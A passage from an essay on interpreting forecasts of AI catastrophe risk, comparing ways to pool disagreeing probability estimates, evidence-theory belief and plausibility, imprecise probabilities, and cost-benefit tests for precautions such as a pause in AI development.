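So they are right that a bare "6%" doesn't justify restricting anyone, and Hickman is right that a government can't avoid judging how likely the danger is. A government can meet both demands by publishing the number with the reasons for it.

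Harford complains instead that even an accurate forecast can be the wrong thing to know. He retells a story about planners at a maker of mainframe computers who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't ask whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government can't work out from an estimate of 2% or 6% whether to prepare for an engineered disease, a war started by mistake or an AI that escapes control, and each calls for different precautions.

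### Combining the two estimates

A reader who does want a single number could combine the two estimates. Averaging them gives 4%. Another common method uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The reader multiplies the two odds, takes the square root and converts the result back into a probability. This gives 3.5%, so the choice of method hardly matters for this pair.

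The choice of formula matters much more when forecasters are far apart, like the sceptical and concerned groups in the 2023 project, who gave 0.12% and 20%. The average of those two probabilities is about 10%. Multiplying their odds, 0.0012 and 0.25, gives 0.0003, and the square root of that is 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%. Changing the formula therefore changes the answer by a factor of about six, with no new evidence about AI.

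Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, conclude that averaging probabilities can be justified as a fair way to represent a group's opinions, but not as the best use of its evidence. The geometric mean of odds suits people who have the same information and interpret it differently. Its main advantage is that it gives the same result whether people update on shared evidence before or after combining their estimates. Suppose both groups learn something that triples the odds of catastrophe. The geometric mean gives 4.9% either way, while the ordinary average gives 21.6% if they update first and 25.1% if they combine first.

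Averaging has a better defence than Dietrich and List allow. If exactly one of the forecasters is right and you have no idea which, the average is the correct probability. *Average probabilities, not log odds* discusses a reader in nearly this position, who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. It also no longer matters whether the reader averages before or after updating on new evidence, because the evidence should change how much the reader trusts each forecaster as well as what each forecaster believes.

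A drawback of the geometric mean is that one very confident optimist can dominate it when probabilities are low. If the sceptics lowered their estimate from 0.12% to one in a million, the average would stay at about 10%, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.05%. If they said zero, the geometric mean would also be zero, however worried the other group was.

A third method is for people who have different information. Suppose two forecasters would both have said 1% before studying the subject, and separate evidence then led one to 2% and the other to 6%. Each has found a reason to be more worried, so someone who knows both reasons should be more worried than either. Multiplying the effects of the two pieces of evidence on the odds gives 11.4%. If both had started at 10% and still ended at 2% and 6%, the same calculation would give 1.2%, because each would have found a reason to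 be less worried.

| Method | 2% and 6% | 0.12% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| Separate evidence, both started at 1% | 11.4% | 2.9% |
| Separate evidence, both started at 10% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

The separate-evidence method fits neither pair well, because the two groups in the 2023 project spent eight weeks exchanging arguments and the AI panel can read published human forecasts. Since the two groups shared most of their information, there is a good case for 1.7%. But 10% is the better figure for a reader who thinks one group has a basically correct view of the world and can't tell which. For the running pair, a figure between 3.5% and 4% is reasonable if the two sides deserve equal weight, which nobody has shown.

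### Reporting ignorance separately

A single number doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes two more numbers, *belief* and *plausibility*, from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief measures the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility is 1 minus the evidence that it won't.

Lohn explains belief and plausibility with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides are certainly blank. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 reflects your ignorance about the three hidden sides.

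For a catastrophe, Lohn writes the evidence as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, and plausibility is *C* + *I*. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and calculates *C*/(*C* + *N*). Two very different experts can then give the same answer:

| [*C*, *N*, *I*] | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
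|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25/1 = 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001/0.004 = 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

The expert in the top row claims to know everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe fairly unlikely. The other expert knows almost nothing, and can't argue strongly for a catastrophe or rule one out. If both say only "25%", a policymaker can't tell them apart.

The same could be true in the running example. An expert with [0.01, 0.49, 0.50] would say 2%, and an AI model with about [0.01, 0.16, 0.83] would say 6%. They would have equally strong evidence for a catastrophe and would differ only on the evidence against it. Lohn recommends also asking forecasters how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Adding these questions would take very little effort, and the answers would help show where the forecasters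 disagree.

They wouldn't be enough to decide what to do, however. With a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%, nearly every precaution looks pointless at the lower bound and essential at the upper one. Lohn's formula gives 25% by assuming that the unknown evidence would resemble the known evidence. Dividing the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe would give about 50%. Lohn suggests that very high plausibilities may motivate more aggressive policy, but they would motivate only people who already lean towards caution.

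Glenn Shafer's 1976 book, which developed the theory of belief functions, did not cover decisions, according to *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018). To illustrate the problem, Denœux describes an investor who knows what each of several shares will pay in three economic scenarios but has no idea which scenario will happen. The investor can discard one share because it never pays more than another and sometimes pays less, which leaves four. The investor would then choose a different share under each of four rules: pick the highest worst-case payoff, the highest best-case payoff, the highest average payoff or the smallest possible regret.

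Taking the average treats all the scenarios as equally likely, so the result depends on how the investor lists them. When Denœux splits one scenario into two, with and without life on Mars, a different share has the highest average. Assigning equal probabilities out of ignorance about AI has the same flaw. It gives a catastrophe 50% if the possibilities are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but 67% if someone lists misuse and loss of control as separate catastrophes.

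Combining experts' beliefs requires another choice. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's belief represents ignorance, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If the rest represents belief that there will be no catastrophe, the combined figure is 4.2% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and the method is better for describing a disagreement than for resolving it.

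### Keeping the whole range

A related answer is to use imprecise probabilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes as a set of probability functions that together represent what a person believes. A reader who can't choose between 2% and 6% could keep every value in that range and update them all when evidence arrives. Evidence that triples the odds would move the range to 5.8% to 16%.

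Philosophers who favour this approach think that vague evidence cannot support a precise number. The difficulty again is deciding how to act. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* gives one natural rule, maximality, under which you prefer one option to another only if it is better at every probability in the range. If neither option is better throughout, you may choose either.

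Elga objects in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (2010) that people who reason like this can turn down a guaranteed profit. His argument works with any range. Suppose an event's probability is between 2% and 6%. One bet costs $4 and pays $100 if the event happens, so it loses $2 on average at 2% and gains $2 at 6%. Another costs $95 and pays $100 if the event doesn't happen, so it gains $3 on average at 2% and loses $1 at 6%. Maximality lets you refuse each bet when it is offered. But the two together cost $99 and always pay $100, so refusing both is a mistake whatever the probability.

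*A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* proposes a rule meant to avoid such problems, but philosophers still disagree about whether any rule can. Even Seamus Bradley, who defends the approach, reached largely negative conclusions after applying it to climate decisions. He thinks decisions are bound to be difficult when uncertainty is this severe.

Maximality gives a clear answer when one option is better across the whole range, so for the running pair it is worth finding out which decisions are the same at 2% and 6%.

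### Two precautions, one of which depends on the gap

A catastrophe in the running pair would kill at least 800 million people. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values preventing each death at $1 million. The loss is then $800 trillion. A precaution is worth taking if

probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × $800 trillion

is greater than its cost. The table applies this to two invented precautions.

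| Precaution | Cost | Share of risk removed | Benefit at 2% | Benefit at 6% | Worth taking if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning system | $0.1 trillion | 1% | $0.16 trillion | $0.48 trillion | 1.25% |
| Long pause in AI development | $7.5 trillion | 25% | $4 trillion | $12 trillion | 3.75% |

The early warning system is worth its cost on either estimate, so the government can build it without settling the dispute. The pause is worthwhile at 6% but not at 2%. Combining the estimates doesn't settle the matter, because the pause is worthwhile at their average, 4%, but not at their geometric mean, 3.5%. The government should admit that the decision is close when it depends on a trivial choice between formulas.

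The other inputs matter at least as much as the probability. The early warning system wouldn't be worth its cost even at 6% if it removed only 0.2% of the risk, and the pause would be worthwhile even at 2% if it removed half. If a pause made AI more dangerous, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on AI development, a higher estimate of the risk would be a stronger reason to avoid it.

The forecasts are little help with this. A commenter on the essay points out that if people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to stop deflecting them. The 2% and 6% likewise depend on the precautions each forecaster expects. The risk without any precautions is also hard to estimate, because companies try to make their AI systems controllable as part of building a good product.

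The value placed on a life can also matter more than the gap between the estimates. US regulators value preventing a death at more than $10 million. At $10 million, the pause would be worthwhile at any risk above 0.375%, so both estimates would support it. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust these calculations because, with so many lives at stake, even a poorly supported 1% appears to justify drastic measures. Their warning is a good reason to demand more evidence before an expensive and irreversible step, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. Another commenter adds that a policy chosen to help if the risk is negligible should also help if the risk is high.

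A government can sometimes make a disputed decision conditional. The human experts' estimate is 5% if AI progress is rapid, which is above the 3.75% that would justify the pause, and 1% if progress is slow, which is below it. A government could prepare for a pause now and begin it only if progress proves rapid, and people who trust the experts and people who trust the AI panel could agree on that plan. A pause may be less effective if it begins later, but both sides put the chance of a catastrophe before the end of 2030 below 0.5%, so the danger during the wait is small on either estimate.

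### What a published estimate should state

Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence. For an estimate that nobody can score in time, a useful explanation would include:

- the exact event, the deadline and what counts as AI causing it
- who made the forecasts, how the organisers chose them and what rewarded them for accuracy, or, for AI models, which versions answered and whether they had read human estimates
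- every individual forecast, the rule used to combine them and the result under at least one other rule
- the same forecasters' probabilities for other dates, for all causes together and for the event not happening
- the evidence for the event, the evidence against it and what remains unknown
- the precautions that the forecasters assume, and how much the risk would change without them
- how the forecasters did on the most similar questions that have resolved
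- which results in the next few years would change the estimate, and by how much
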